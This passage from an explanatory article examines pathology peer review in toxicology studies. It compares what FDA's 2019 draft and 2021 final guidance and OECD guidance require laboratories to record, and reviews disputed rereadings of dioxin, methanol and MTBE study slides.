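If the study pathologist and the reviewer still disagree on an important point, they can consult another expert or refer the question to a pathology working group, a panel that examines the disputed slides and issues consensus diagnoses. Crissman and colleagues reserve these panels for substantive issues that affect the treatment-related findings or the highest dose without effects. Sponsors can also convene one to reassure themselves about a result, or to answer a regulator's questions after the study ends.

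A typical panel has about five voting members, chosen for their experience in toxicologic pathology and their knowledge of the organ. Before the panel meets, a peer-review pathologist re-examines the relevant tissue, including borderline lesions. The chair, who generally doesn't vote, selects at least the slides on which the earlier readers differed significantly, and may include every slide of the organ.

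The panel members examine coded slides without knowing the dose or the earlier diagnoses. Each writes down a diagnosis and then votes. If opinions vary widely, the panel discusses the lesion, looks at the slide again and takes another vote. The majority's choice becomes the consensus diagnosis. The chair then breaks the code and counts the lesions in each dose group. The members can't change a diagnosis after that, so they can't adjust their answers once they see how the totals affect the study.

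A panel can reach a "consensus" diagnosis despite considerable disagreement. If its members voted three to two for adenoma in rat 47's kidney, for example, the consensus diagnosis would be adenoma.

Majority voting improves accuracy if the members are usually right and make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each of five pathologists has an 80% chance of classifying a growth correctly. The chance that at least three of them are right is about 94%. But if the growth is misleading and each pathologist has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 32% of the time, less often than a single pathologist. Real panels probably fall short of 94% in the first case, because their members have similar training and discuss the difficult cases before they vote again.

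The panel's membership may also affect its independence. In the procedure NIEHS describes for an unresolved disagreement, the working group includes the study pathologist and the peer-review pathologist. They can explain what they saw in the rest of the study, but each has already taken a position on the disputed slides and may recognise them even though they are coded.

### How the National Toxicology Program does it

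The National Toxicology Program (NTP) commissions its own studies of substances people are exposed to, and it reviews those studies more heavily than a sponsor normally would. The National Cancer Institute awarded the first contract for this kind of review in 1978, for its long-term cancer studies. In its 2013 proposal, NTP said that the reviews had corrected erroneous data and that feedback to the laboratories' pathologists had improved their first readings. It didn't say how many errors the reviewers had found.

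The process starts with a review of the pathology data, without the slides, to decide what to re-examine and to make the terms match the programme's specifications. After the specimen audit, a second pathologist, called the quality assessment pathologist, reads a selection of the slides, usually after the study pathologist has finalised the results. Finally, a working group examines the treatment-related findings, confirms the tumours and resolves any remaining differences. The programme convenes a working group for almost every toxicity study, while a sponsor uses one when it has a serious dispute.

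The programme now involves the study pathologist less than it once did. In the procedure Yoshitomi described in 1995, if a panel of six to eight pathologists disagreed with a diagnosis, it recommended that the study pathologist look again. If the study pathologist accepted the panel's view, he or she corrected the original diagnosis. NIEHS now says the study pathologist is generally not involved. The quality assessment pathologist resolves most differences in consultation with one of the institute's own pathologists, and the working group decides the rest.

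This arrangement spares the study pathologist from having to defend or abandon a diagnosis under pressure. It also excludes from the discussion the one person who has read every slide, and who might know, for example, that a lesion the panel finds unusual was common among the controls. By contrast, in a sponsor's contemporaneous review, the study pathologist stays in charge but may have to negotiate with an employee of the laboratory's client.

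The programme doesn't review every study equally. Its pathology specifications for immune-system studies (NTP, 2015) called first for a small review by the quality assessment pathologist, a programme pathologist and at least one other pathologist. If these reviewers found major discrepancies or couldn't settle their differences, a working group of seven to ten would meet. If the tests of immune function and the first reading of the slides had both found nothing, the programme's staff would decide whether anyone should re-examine the slides. That saves work, but if the study pathologist missed a lesion, there might be no second reader to find it.

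The programme has also proposed using fewer separate readers. Under the older arrangement, one contractor did the second reading and another coordinated the working group. The 2013 proposal gave both jobs to the quality assessment pathologist to save time and money. The working group would still decide the disputed diagnoses, but the pathologist who had raised the disputes would help to manage the meeting.

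NIEHS uses its own software to record every diagnosis that the quality assessment pathologist or the working group changes, along with the study pathologist's original diagnosis. It can then count how often its reviewers overrule the first reading and see whether the changes made a substance look more or less harmful. Pathologists in a sponsor's contemporaneous review don't usually document their discussions, so the same count may be impossible there.

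## What must be recorded, and what may go unrecorded

When two pathologists settle a disagreement before the study pathologist signs the report, the regulator may never learn that they disagreed. FDA accepts this, and in its 2021 guidance it asks laboratories to record much more about how they carried out a peer review than about what changed as a result.

### What FDA recommends

The guidance consists of nine questions and answers. It uses "should" for recommendations, so a laboratory can skip peer review or handle it in another way that satisfies the GLP regulations. If a laboratory plans a review, FDA recommends including it in the protocol or an amendment and giving the reviewer written procedures before the work begins. The quality assurance unit can then check that the laboratory did what it planned.

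In a contemporaneous review, the study pathologist first writes a narrative of their diagnoses and interpretations. Afterwards, the peer-review pathologist signs and dates a peer-review statement, which the laboratory includes in the final study report. FDA wants the statement to cover:

- who carried out the review, and on what dates
- whether the review was contemporaneous or retrospective
- whether it complied with the GLP regulations
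- which tissues the reviewer examined under the microscope, from which animals and dose groups, and the basis for choosing them
- whether the reviewer used glass slides or scanned images
- whether both pathologists agreed with the terms, diagnoses and interpretations in the pathology report
- for a contemporaneous review, whether the reviewer read the study pathologist's narrative before or during the review
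- which data and documents the reviewer used.

Most of these items would help another pathologist repeat the review. They could use the animal numbers and the list of tissues to find the same slides in the archive. The list of documents would show whether the original reviewer knew, for example, that the treated rats had heavier kidneys.

The item on agreement doesn't show whether the pathologists disagreed at first, because it concerns the pathology report, which the study pathologist finishes after their discussion. They could sign the same statement whether they agreed about every slide from the start or argued over a dozen liver sections for a week. If the reviewer concurs, FDA allows the sponsor to submit a statement that the review took place and that the report reflects the consensus of both pathologists.

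FDA also says that the pathology report doesn't need to document changes from a contemporaneous review, which it considers part of the "iterative" process of diagnosis. After a retrospective review, both the amendment and the peer-review statement should record the changes. If the study director has already signed the final study report, they amend it as necessary.

In the invented liver study, the date of signing can determine whether the regulator sees the original NOAEL, even though the slides and arguments are the same. The study pathologist sets the NOAEL at 50 mg in the narrative. The sponsor's reviewer disputes two minimal cases in the 200 mg group, and the study pathologist comes to agree and raises the NOAEL to 200 mg. With a safety factor of 100, this raises the acceptable daily dose for people from 0.5 to 2 mg per kg of body weight. If the two pathologists agree the day before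 the study pathologist signs the pathology report, the report gives 200 mg and needn't mention 50. If they agree the day after, the signed report gives 50 mg, an amendment changes it to 200, and the regulator can read both.

The laboratory keeps more records when the pathologists can't resolve a disagreement. The disagreement should go through a transparent and unbiased process that the laboratory has already set out in writing, such as referral to a pathology working group. The laboratory documents that it followed the process, and appends a separate report of the consensus diagnoses to the final study report. It also keeps records of communications about differences of opinion, including meeting minutes, in the study file. The study file stays at the laboratory, so a regulator's reviewer who has only the final report won't see those records.

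It isn't clear whether a laboratory should keep such records when the two pathologists reach agreement by themselves. FDA's recommendation comes right after its advice on unresolved differences, so a laboratory could reasonably conclude that it needs no record of a disagreement the pathologists settled in a ten-minute phone call. Another might apply the recommendation to every difference of opinion. Lanning said on FDA's podcast that the study file should include records of all communications, but she too was describing what happens when informal discussion fails.

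### Why a draft diagnosis isn't raw data

The signature matters because of how FDA applies the term "raw data" to pathology. US regulations define raw data as the records of original observations needed to reconstruct and evaluate the study report. Anyone who changes an entry has to leave the original readable, give a reason, and sign and date the change. The weight a technician writes down at the balance is raw data because nobody can weigh the same rat at the same age again.

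FDA stated in the preamble to its 1987 revision of the GLP rules that, for histopathology, only the pathologist's signed and dated final report is raw data. FDA's *非临床毒理学研究中的病理学同行评审* (2019), a Chinese translation of the agency's draft guidance on peer review, includes this statement, and FDA cites the 1987 rule again in the final guidance. A study pathologist who changes a diagnosis before signing the report is therefore not altering raw data.

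This makes more sense for a slide than for a body weight, because the slide is still there after the pathologist has read it. If a regulator doubts the diagnosis of a growth in a rat's kidney, another pathologist can examine the same slide without needing the first pathologist's notes.

*Pathology raw data in nonclinical laboratory studies for the pharmaceutical industry* (Geoly and Kerlin, 2004) presents this reading of the rules as a consensus between industry and FDA. The paper discusses it alongside medical diagnosis, in which a doctor also revises a provisional opinion as more evidence comes in.

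A second reading of the slide can help a regulator determine whether the growth is an adenoma. However, it can't show what the study pathologist thought before the sponsor's reviewer called, or why the pathologist changed their mind. If nobody writes down the first judgment, it is as hard to recover as a body weight that nobody recorded last month.

The slides are also a less practical safeguard than they seem, because a regulator needs a reason to choose one study, and one organ within it, from a great many. A note that the NOAEL rose from 50 to 200 mg during peer review would be such a reason, but FDA doesn't ask the laboratory to put that note in the pathology report.

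Before FDA published its draft, people already disagreed about how far the GLP rules should reach into peer review. Settiagounder wrote two papers on the question in 2017, one of them about raw data. *The Pathology Community's Interpretation of Settiagounder’s Proposals on GLP Process* (Bennet, 2019) replied in a letter to the journal that had published them.

### What FDA took out of the draft

In *GLP Related Guidance Update*, a talk giving her own views, Lanning (2022) said that FDA's working group had begun its discussions nine years earlier. Her reasons for the guidance included inconsistent procedures and documentation, and a lack of transparency. FDA sometimes issues public warning letters to companies about serious violations, but Lanning cited none in the talk or on the podcast, and she described no case in which a sponsor had pressed a pathologist to change a diagnosis. The regulations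 don't mention peer review, so an inspector who objected to how a laboratory conducted it would have had to rely on a more general rule, such as the duty to follow the protocol.

FDA's draft, released at the end of July 2019, was also nonbinding, but FDA recommended much fuller records of contemporaneous reviews in it than it later did. It recommended that the study pathologist analyse all the slides and draft a pathology report before the review. It also recommended that the laboratory have procedures for tracking every change to the study pathologist's interpretations, and keep the review's worksheets and electronic files in the study records. If the review changed the study pathologist's overall interpretation of the study, FDA said the peer-review statement should record this and the final pathology report should discuss it where appropriate.

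FDA also wanted the reviewer to document any difference in interpretation before discussing it with the study pathologist. Brennan (2019) quoted this passage in *Pathology Peer Review in Toxicology Studies*, a news report for the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, when the draft came out. In the liver study, the reviewer would have written "two minimal cases at 200 mg are within normal limits" before calling the study pathologist. The study records would then have contained both pathologists' opinions from before their discussion, although the reviewer would normally have already seen the study pathologist's diagnoses.

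FDA kept none of these recommendations about contemporaneous changes unchanged in its final guidance. It doesn't ask the reviewer to write down disagreements first. It presents an audit trail as one option among several, and it says that the pathology report needn't document the changes. The study pathologist writes a narrative about the "available" slides instead of a draft report based on all of them. That gives the laboratory more freedom in scheduling, but the review can start before the study pathologist has reached a conclusion about every organ. If the two pathologists discuss the livers while the kidneys are still unread, the reviewer may influence the study pathologist's first opinion about the kidneys.

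FDA described peer review in much the same way in the draft and final versions but drew different conclusions. In the draft, FDA said that transparency mattered because contemporaneous review takes place while the evaluation is still subjective, iterative and collaborative. In the final version, FDA gave the iterative nature of the work as the reason the changes did not have to be documented.

The final guidance is stricter in other respects. FDA added the animal numbers, the dose groups, the basis for choosing the tissues, the slide format and the list of documents to the peer-review statement. In the draft, FDA asked the laboratory's management to protect the study pathologist's independence, but it now asks both management and the sponsor to protect the independence of the study pathologist and the peer-review pathologist. A regulator can now learn more from the statement about what the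 reviewer looked at, but less about what changed because of the reviewer's opinion.

The final guidance dropped the recommendation to document disagreements before discussing them. FDA described the revisions as "editorial changes" for clarity when it announced the guidance in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, but that is a poor description of this change. FDA said in the notice that it had considered the comments it received, but didn't explain which comments led to which changes. According to Lanning, more than 25 organisations and individuals submitted over 350 comments, and the working group assessed each one.

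Pathologists' societies were among those who objected to parts of the draft or asked for different wording. The European Society of Toxicologic Pathology told its members in its newsletter (ESTP, 2019) that the draft introduced new requirements meant to protect data integrity and that toxicologic pathologists were having lively discussions about it. The society sent FDA a table that went through every paragraph and suggested new wording where it thought this necessary. Its American counterpart had replied a month earlier, and several companies' pathology groups wrote separately. FDA's final recommendations are closer to established practice than its draft was, so the comments probably had some effect, but we can't tell from this which arguments persuaded the agency.

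FDA's explanations don't fully match the final text either. On the FDA podcast about the final guidance, Lanning said that management should enforce procedures to track all changes to a study pathologist's interpretations, with an audit trail when appropriate. That is close to the wording of the 2019 draft, and a laboratory that relied on it would keep fuller records than one that relied on the final guidance. FDA's "Guidance Snapshot", a short summary of the final guidance, includes blinding procedures in its description of the review, a detail that appeared in the draft but not in the final guidance.

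The discussion continued after 2021, and a review of the final guidance appeared in 2024. The Society of Toxicologic Pathology's policy committee worked on it with pathology societies around the world and with the Society of Quality Assurance, whose members carry out conformance checks.

### What OECD asks laboratories to keep

OECD dealt with the same problem five years before FDA's draft. A group led by the United Kingdom, with members from six other countries, began work on OECD's guidance in 2010. The US members came from FDA and EPA. According to ESTP, the guidance substantially affected peer review in industry because it added formal steps to make the process transparent. The pathology societies corresponded with the group while it was writing the guidance, and published their own review of it in 2015.

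OECD goes further than FDA's final guidance on reporting changes to the study pathologist's interpretation. If the reviewer's findings differed significantly from the original interpretation, the final report should discuss how the two pathologists handled the difference and what the study pathologist changed. OECD makes no exception for changes made before the signature. Raising a NOAEL from 50 to 200 mg is surely significant, so on OECD's advice the regulator would read about it even if the change came before the signature.

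OECD doesn't define "significantly", however, and leaves the laboratory to decide. If there are no significant differences, a statement that the review took place and that the pathology report presents the agreed findings is usually enough. A laboratory that wanted to avoid attention could decide that a difference over two minimal lesions was too small to report, even though those lesions determined the NOAEL. A rule would be easier to apply if it listed the consequences that make a difference significant, such as any change to a target organ, a NOAEL or the number of tumours.

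OECD also asks the laboratory to keep all correspondence between the sponsor, the laboratory's representatives and the peer-review pathologist about the evaluation of the reviewed slides, including minutes of teleconferences between the sponsor and the laboratory. An inspector could therefore read an email in which the sponsor's pathologist argued that the liver findings were normal variation. OECD classifies both this correspondence and the details of who reviewed which tissues and when as raw data, so it uses the term more broadly than FDA did in 1987. The laboratory must keep the slides and wax blocks for as long as it keeps the raw data.

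The reviewer's own notes are an exception. OECD says that the study file doesn't normally have to include notes on individual slides. But its summary of expectations also says that the reporting should be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct the process and the "opinions expressed". These recommendations are hard to reconcile if the pathologists settle everything in conversation, because the reviewer can discard the notes, there are no emails, and the final statement gives only the opinion they reached.

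The three documents compare as follows for a contemporaneous review:

| Record | OECD, 2014 | FDA draft, 2019 | FDA final, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study pathologist's conclusions before the review | No specific recommendation | Draft report after reading all the slides | Narrative on the available slides |
| Reviewer's objections before discussion | Notes on individual slides can normally go | Reviewer documents them first | No specific recommendation |
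| Changes to individual diagnoses | Final report discusses significant changes | Laboratory tracks all changes | Audit trail or locked diagnoses are options |
| Changes to the overall interpretation | Final report discusses significant changes | Peer-review statement records them | Pathology report need not mention them |
| Correspondence | All correspondence about the reviewed slides among sponsor, laboratory and reviewer | Correspondence about the reading of the slides | Communications about differences of opinion |
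| Signed peer-review statement | In the study file | In the study file and final report | In the final report |

A laboratory can satisfy both OECD and FDA by following whichever asks for more on each point. FDA says in its final guidance that a pathology report doesn't have to explain that the NOAEL changed during peer review, but nothing in the guidance prevents the report from doing so.

Both organisations also allow a reviewer to work outside a GLP laboratory, since the best expert on a lesion may not work in one. In that case, OECD wants the decision recorded in both the study plan and the final report, and justified in the study plan. The study director must be satisfied with things like the reviewer's experience, the custody and security of the slides, and the validation of any software. These checks protect the slides and documents but don't address the reviewer's relationship with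 the sponsor.

### Whether a draft deserves a record

The best argument for leaving draft changes unrecorded is that a draft isn't yet a finding. FDA acknowledged in its 2019 draft guidance that a pathology report can change repeatedly until the study pathologist signs it. A pathologist who has read 30 livers may decide that the first ten grades were too harsh and correct them. A record of every correction would mostly show the pathologist learning what the rat livers in that study look like.

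That argument is persuasive for notes a pathologist makes halfway through the slides, but less so for the narrative, which the study pathologist writes to set down an opinion before hearing the reviewer's. By then the pathologist has compared the dose groups and decided which changes the substance caused. That opinion can still be corrected, but so can the opinion in a signed report. FDA recommends writing the narrative but doesn't say that the laboratory should keep or submit it. If the laboratory discards it, nobody else can read it, although the peer-review statement will still confirm that the reviewer did.

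Peer review also works better if the study pathologist can say "I missed that" without worrying about how it will look to a regulator, or to a lawyer years later. If every remark went on file, some pathologists might defend a weak diagnosis to avoid leaving a written admission of error. Others might raise their doubts only in informal conversation, which would make the official record tidier but less truthful.

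A laboratory can record the change without recording the conversation, though. An entry such as "liver, rat 23: minimal degeneration changed to no finding after peer review; within the range seen in controls" would not embarrass a competent pathologist. FDA also expects this much after a retrospective review, when the study pathologist has to correct a signed report. If pathologists can speak candidly when a change requires an amendment, they can probably do so when it requires a line in a change log.

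A stronger objection to the 2019 proposal is that reviewers might be less candid if they had to write down each difference before any discussion. Many apparent disagreements turn out to be slips, such as a finding entered for the wrong animal, or two names for one lesion. A reviewer who had to record each one formally might stop mentioning the small ones. The laboratory could avoid this by asking for an advance note only where the difference might affect a target organ or the NOAEL.

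The number of changes matters too, but it is easy to exaggerate. Suppose a reviewer examines 3,000 slides from a two-year study and the study pathologist changes an entry on 2% of them. Those 60 changes would fit on two or three pages. Most would concern terminology or a single grade, and a regulator could skip them. FDA's draft had already proposed a sensible division in which the laboratory would keep the individual changes in its own records and the peer-review statement would report only changes to the overall interpretation. In the liver study, the changes to the two rats' grades would have stayed in the laboratory's records, and the regulator would have read that the NOAEL had moved from 50 to 200 mg.

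The study pathologist's signature settles who must answer for the report, because by signing, the pathologist adopts every diagnosis in it, whoever suggested it. A defender of the current practice can point to this, but the signature doesn't show how the pathologist reached the opinion. Someone can sign in good faith after giving too much weight to a confident reviewer who has studied the compound for years.

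### What a paying sponsor changes

The main argument for keeping a record is that the peer-review pathologist is often the sponsor's employee, involved since the study's design if the sponsor follows Hailey's advice. The sponsor usually gains if the study supports a higher safe dose, and a contract laboratory depends on sponsors for business. When the study pathologist withdraws a finding during a contemporaneous review, the reader of the report can't tell whether the reviewer was right about the slide or the laboratory wanted to please a client.

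FDA devotes one of its nine questions to "undue influence" but doesn't define the term. It can't mean all influence, because the purpose of peer review is to let a second expert change the first one's mind, and FDA acknowledges that sponsors need to interact with study staff. Whether the influence is proper depends on the reasons the reviewer gives. A reviewer may point out that the same change appears in a control rat but shouldn't bring up next year's contract, even though both conversations could produce the same final table.

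Sponsors don't always benefit from fewer findings. A company that overlooks liver damage in rats may go on to injure volunteers in a trial, or spend years on a drug that later fails. This is a good reason to expect most sponsors' reviewers to be careful. The reason is weaker for a borderline lesion at a middle dose, where the company can sincerely prefer the more convenient of two defensible diagnoses.

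There is also reason to keep a record even without evidence that sponsors misbehave. At present, an honest sponsor can't prove that its reviewer's suggestions were even-handed, because the pathology report needn't contain the evidence. With a change log, the sponsor could show that its reviewer had added findings as well as removed them, and that the study pathologist had applied the new threshold to the controls.

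The changes recorded in such a log could lean in one direction even if the reviewer was neutral. Suppose that a review changed 12 diagnoses in treated animals, and that ten of the changes made the substance look less harmful. If each change were equally likely to go either way, ten or more would go in that direction only about 2% of the time. But the study pathologist knew the dose groups, and Neef and colleagues argued that such knowledge biases a pathologist towards finding a hazard. If so, a neutral reviewer would remove more findings than they added. A regulator could use the count to decide that the study deserved a closer look, but would need the reasons and the slides to judge whether the changes were right.

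### Locked diagnoses and audit trails

FDA suggests two ways to make a contemporaneous review more transparent. The laboratory can implement an audit trail, or it can hold the review after the study pathologist's diagnoses are fixed or locked in an electronic system. FDA's 2019 draft combined these in one procedure, in which the laboratory would lock the pathology data before the review so that the audit trail captured every later change.

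An audit trail and a lock work best together. If a laboratory starts the audit trail only after the peer review, as the pathology societies advise in *Recommendations for pathology peer review*, even a well-kept trail can contain nothing about the changes made during the review. A lock with no record of later changes shows that the study pathologist had completed a set of diagnoses, but if the laboratory unlocks the system and overwrites them, nobody can compare the two versions.

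In the liver study, the laboratory would lock the tables with four affected rats at 200 mg. After the reviewer examined the slides, the study pathologist would reopen two entries and change them from minimal to no finding. For each change, the system would store the old grade, the new grade, the study pathologist's name, the date and a reason. An inspector could check whether the study pathologist had also reconsidered the one minimal case in the controls. If nobody had reopened that entry, the inspector would have grounds to ask why the new threshold applied only to treated rats.

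This would require little of the laboratory beyond some time and discipline, and NIEHS already keeps the original diagnosis alongside each one that its reviewers change. But the reason field is only useful if people enter an actual reason. "Changed following peer review" shows only when the diagnosis changed. The lock also can't record earlier conversations. A sponsor's pathologist who is in touch with the study pathologist from the design stage could mention over the phone that the compound always produces harmless changes in the liver. The locked diagnoses would then already reflect the sponsor's view.

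A more serious gap is that the NOAEL can change without any diagnosis changing. Suppose the reviewer accepts all four liver findings at 200 mg but persuades the study pathologist that they are too slight to be harmful. The laboratory's locked tables do not change, so an audit trail limited to diagnoses would contain no entry. The NOAEL still rises from 50 to 200 mg, because the pathologist has rewritten one sentence of the narrative. To catch this, the laboratory would have to keep the pre-review narrative and record the reason for any change to its conclusions.

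FDA presents both measures as options, so a laboratory can follow the guidance without adopting either. FDA also doesn't ask for the audit trail to be included in the final study report, so even if a laboratory keeps one, a regulator's reviewer may have to request it or rely on an inspector to read it at the laboratory. The 2019 draft would have put a record of a change to the overall interpretation in the peer-review statement, where the person deciding on a safe dose would see it.

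## Disputes over changed diagnoses

After a retrospective review, the original diagnoses remain on record beside the new ones. Regulators have had to choose between conflicting readings of the same tissue several times, including in studies of dioxin, methanol, PFOA and glyphosate. Readers can easily see how the tumour counts changed in these cases, but finding out why is much harder.

### Three readings of one dioxin study

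In 1978, Richard Kociba and colleagues at Dow Chemical reported that rats developed cancer after eating food containing TCDD, one of the dioxins. Dioxins are industrial by-products, and paper mills that bleached pulp with chlorine released them in their wastewater. The rats received daily doses of 1, 10 or 100 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kg of body weight. The clearest effect was in the livers of female rats.

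Pathologists have re-read the liver slides twice. EPA asked Robert Squire for an independent review, which he finished in 1980, and a pathology working group examined the slides again in 1990. EPA's *Carcinogenicity of TCDD in Animals* (2003), a draft chapter of the agency's dioxin reassessment, compares the three readings. These are the numbers of female rats with a liver tumour, benign or malignant:

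| Reading | Control | 1 ng | 10 ng | 100 ng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kociba, 1978 | 9 of 86 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| Squire, 1980 | 16 of 86 (19%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 33 of 47 (70%) |
| Working group, 1990 | 2 of 86 (2%) | 1 of 50 (2%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |

In the three readings, the number of rats with tumours at 10 ng was 18, 27 and 9 out of 50. But in all three, 10 ng was the lowest dose with a detectable increase in liver tumours. A toxicologist who needed only the highest dose without extra liver tumours would therefore get 1 ng from any of them.

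Kociba had reported no increase in tumours at 1 ng, but Squire found rare cancers of the nose or palate in two male rats at that dose, and one of them also had tongue cancer. EPA thought this might mean that 1 ng had an effect, although tumours at these sites didn't rise steadily with the dose.

The choice of reading matters more for cancer potency, which is the extra risk per unit of dose. At 10 ng, the percentage of rats with tumours is higher than in controls by 26 points in Kociba's reading, 35 in Squire's and 16 in the working group's 1990 reading. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, these differences come to 2.6, 3.5 and 1.6 points per nanogram. By this rough calculation, dioxin is about 60% as potent in the working group's reading as in Kociba's, and less than half as potent as in Squire's. A regulator would fit a curve to all the dose groups, so an official estimate wouldn't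 change in exactly these proportions.

The working group classified liver growths using refined criteria published in 1986 and 1989. The first two readers had counted "nodules", a category that EPA treats as interchangeable with benign tumours, and the newer criteria evidently excluded many of them. The group also found fewer cancers, including four at the top dose compared with Kociba's 11.

The paper industry paid for the 1990 reading, according to *Industries' PR Campaign Rekindles Dioxin Debate* (Bailey, 1992), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Roanoke Times. Paper companies hired five pathologists, who spent most of two days in a Maryland laboratory and decided each slide by majority vote. Neither EPA's chapter nor Bailey's article mentions whether the pathologists knew the doses. Squire told Bailey that "there wasn't much unanimity" and called the result uncertain, but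 the table of counts shows neither the disagreement nor the uncertainty.

Bailey says Squire oversaw the recount, while EPA attributes the review to another pathologist, Sauer. If Bailey is right, the person who had found the most tumours in 1980 helped produce the lowest count ten years later. That would suggest the criteria had changed more than the pathologists' ability to see the growths.

The industry's trade association immediately used the result to demand looser dioxin rules, writing to FDA, EPA and the president's science adviser in June 1990. Looser rules could have spared paper makers the cost of new equipment and weakened legal claims against them. Ellen Silbergeld, a toxicologist at the University of Maryland, objected that the industry's campaign wasn't about science. But Bailey reports that EPA didn't dispute the recount itself.

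Even if the new counts were right, they could justify only a modest change. Under a straight-line model, cutting the potency to 60% raises the permitted exposure by a factor of about 1.6. Some of the limits under discussion were far higher. In late 1989, before the recount, paper makers had backed a limit of 7.2 parts per quadrillion for water in Georgia, about 550 times EPA's guideline of 0.013. To defend a limit that high, they needed to show that dioxin is harmless below some threshold.

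The slides soon became evidence in that argument too. Goodman and Sauer extended the review to signs of poisoning in the liver, and reported in 1992 that nearly all the tumours were in visibly damaged livers. If dioxin causes cancer only by damaging the liver first, a dose too low to cause damage might be safe. EPA answered that male rats' livers are also damaged at high doses, but males don't get liver tumours, so damage can't be the whole explanation. It also had a second study, by the National Toxicology Program, in which male rats had more thyroid tumours than the controls at only 1.4 ng. EPA's *Dose-Response Characterization* (2004), another draft chapter of the reassessment, found no firm scientific basis for abandoning the straight-line method.

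### Lymphoma or infection

The dispute over the Ramazzini Institute's studies was about whether certain growths were cancer. The institute, an independent non-profit laboratory near Bologna, has tested more than 200 substances on rodents, and it keeps the animals until they die naturally instead of ending the study at two years. Several of its studies reported increases in lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells called lymphocytes. Lymphocytes also gather in infected tissue, so a lung full of them can be a sign of infection or lymphoma. Many of the institute's rats had lung infections at the end of their lives, and the European Food Safety Authority and others had questioned its lymphoma findings.

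In April 2010 three pathologists and two technicians from the National Toxicology Program visited the institute, which had suggested its methanol study for review. They audited the data and specimens and found only minor discrepancies, about as many as usual for such laboratories. But when the pathologists looked at the slides, they diagnosed fewer tumours and more inflammation than the institute had.

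EPA was using some of the institute's studies to assess the risks of chemicals, and in June 2010 it put four assessments on hold. It then sponsored a fuller review with the National Toxicology Program, covering methanol, the petrol additives MTBE and ETBE, and vinyl chloride and acrylonitrile, which are used to make plastics. A contractor, Experimental Pathology Laboratories, supplied pathologists to re-read the slides in February 2011, and a working group met at the institute that April. National Toxicology Program (2011) reported good agreement on vinyl chloride, acrylonitrile and ETBE, but not on methanol and MTBE.

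For methanol, three quality assessment pathologists first examined 13,011 slides from 800 rats, and the working group then examined 744 slides from 367 of them. Gift, Caldwell and colleagues (2013), in *Scientific Considerations for Evaluating Cancer Bioassays Conducted by the Ramazzini Institute*, an analysis by EPA scientists, set out all three counts of rats with lymphoma or leukaemia, in groups of about 100:

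| Sex and reading | Control | 500 ppm | 5,000 ppm | 20,000 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Males, institute | 26 | 31 | 35 | 39 |
| Males, quality assessment | 16 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Males, working group | 13 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Females, institute | 12 | 21 | 22 | 25 |
| Females, quality assessment | 9 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Females, working group | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The institute's counts rise with the dose in both sexes. In the other two readings, the counts do not rise with the dose, and the top-dose males have fewer cancers than the controls.

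The working group followed international guidelines for lymphoma, which require, among other things, that the abnormal lymphocytes disrupt the structure of the organ and spread aggressively through it. In practice, the members usually diagnosed lymphoma in the lung only if they also saw it in another organ, such as the spleen or liver. The institute had recorded 43 males with lymphoma only in the lungs, and the group accepted one of these diagnoses. But this accounts for only about half the difference between the institute's total and the group's. The institute had also diagnosed lymphoma or leukaemia in several tissues in 88 males, and the group counted 44.

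Gift and colleagues point out that the working group saw only a selection of slides, and sometimes had to judge a lung without the slides from other organs in which a quality assessment pathologist had already diagnosed lymphoma. A rat could therefore fail the working group's test because its members had not been given the slide that would have confirmed the cancer. This may be one reason the working group's counts are lower than the quality assessment pathologists' in nearly every group of rats.

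The MTBE results were more mixed. The working group didn't know the rats' doses, their sex or the earlier diagnoses. It found testicular tumours in 3, 5 and 11 males, from the controls to the top dose, the same counts as the institute. It cut the number of females with lymphoma or leukaemia from 2, 7 and 12 to 0, 1 and 4, but the number still rose with the dose. It also found far more infection than the institute had recorded. Among the control males, for example, it diagnosed inflammation of the nose in 34 of 60 rats, compared with the institute's ten.

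Infection could explain why the institute found too many lymphomas, but it doesn't fully explain why its counts rose with the dose. If its pathologists had mistaken infection for cancer equally often in every group, the controls would have gained as many false lymphomas as the treated rats. In the methanol study, the institute diagnosed 13 more cases than the working group among the control males and 31 more among the top-dose males. Methanol may have made the inflammation worse or harder to tell from cancer. The institute's pathologists may have known the doses and leaned towards diagnosing cancer in the treated animals, or the working group may have rejected some real lymphomas. We can't tell from the counts which of these happened.

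The institute's researchers supported their findings by noting that the body turns several of the substances linked to lymphoma in their studies, including methanol and MTBE, into formaldehyde, which other research has linked to leukaemia in people. Gift and colleagues took this argument seriously. They also observed that the institute had reported dose-related increases in lymphoma or leukaemia for only ten of its 200 or more substances, which makes it less likely that lung infections were regularly causing false results. But other laboratories had tested seven of the ten and mostly hadn't found such an increase.

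EPA settled the matter with a general rule. In its *Update on Ramazzini Institute Data in IRIS Assessments*, the agency decided not to rely on the institute's lymphoma and leukaemia data in these assessments, but to keep considering its findings on solid tumours. The rule is easy to apply but doesn't fit the evidence very well. Cancers of the inner ear are solid tumours, yet the working group reduced their count from 24 to 7 in males given the top dose of methanol. In females given MTBE, the increase in lymphomas remained after the review, but EPA still set those data aside.

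The finding of "good agreement" on ETBE also leaves out a disagreement about solid tumours. The institute had diagnosed eight tumours of the mouth, five of them at the top dose, and the reviewers confirmed none. The disagreement appears in Experimental Pathology Laboratories' *Amended Pathology Quality Assessment Review and PWG Coordinator's Report* (2011), which includes a worksheet for every animal. In one control rat, the institute diagnosed a benign tumour of the mouth, the quality assessment pathologist called it a minimal overgrowth of cells, and the working group called the tissue normal.

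### Checking an industry summary

Similar worksheets from the 2010 visit make it possible to check a summary against the recorded diagnoses. The Methanol Institute, an industry body with a stake in the findings, obtained them through a freedom of information request. George Cruzan, a toxicologist who had already questioned the lymphoma findings in print, compared the diagnoses and concluded in *Evaluation of the Ramazzini Foundation Study of Methanol in Rats* (2011) that the visitors' readings didn't support an increase in cancer from methanol.

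Cruzan's main figures are accurate. The visiting pathologists had read slides only from the control and top-dose males. By Cruzan's count, they diagnosed lymphoma, leukaemia or a related cancer in 13 controls and 9 top-dose rats. The working group's counts the following year were 13 and 8. For ear cancers, Cruzan counted 6 controls and 9 top-dose rats, while the working group counted 5 and 7.

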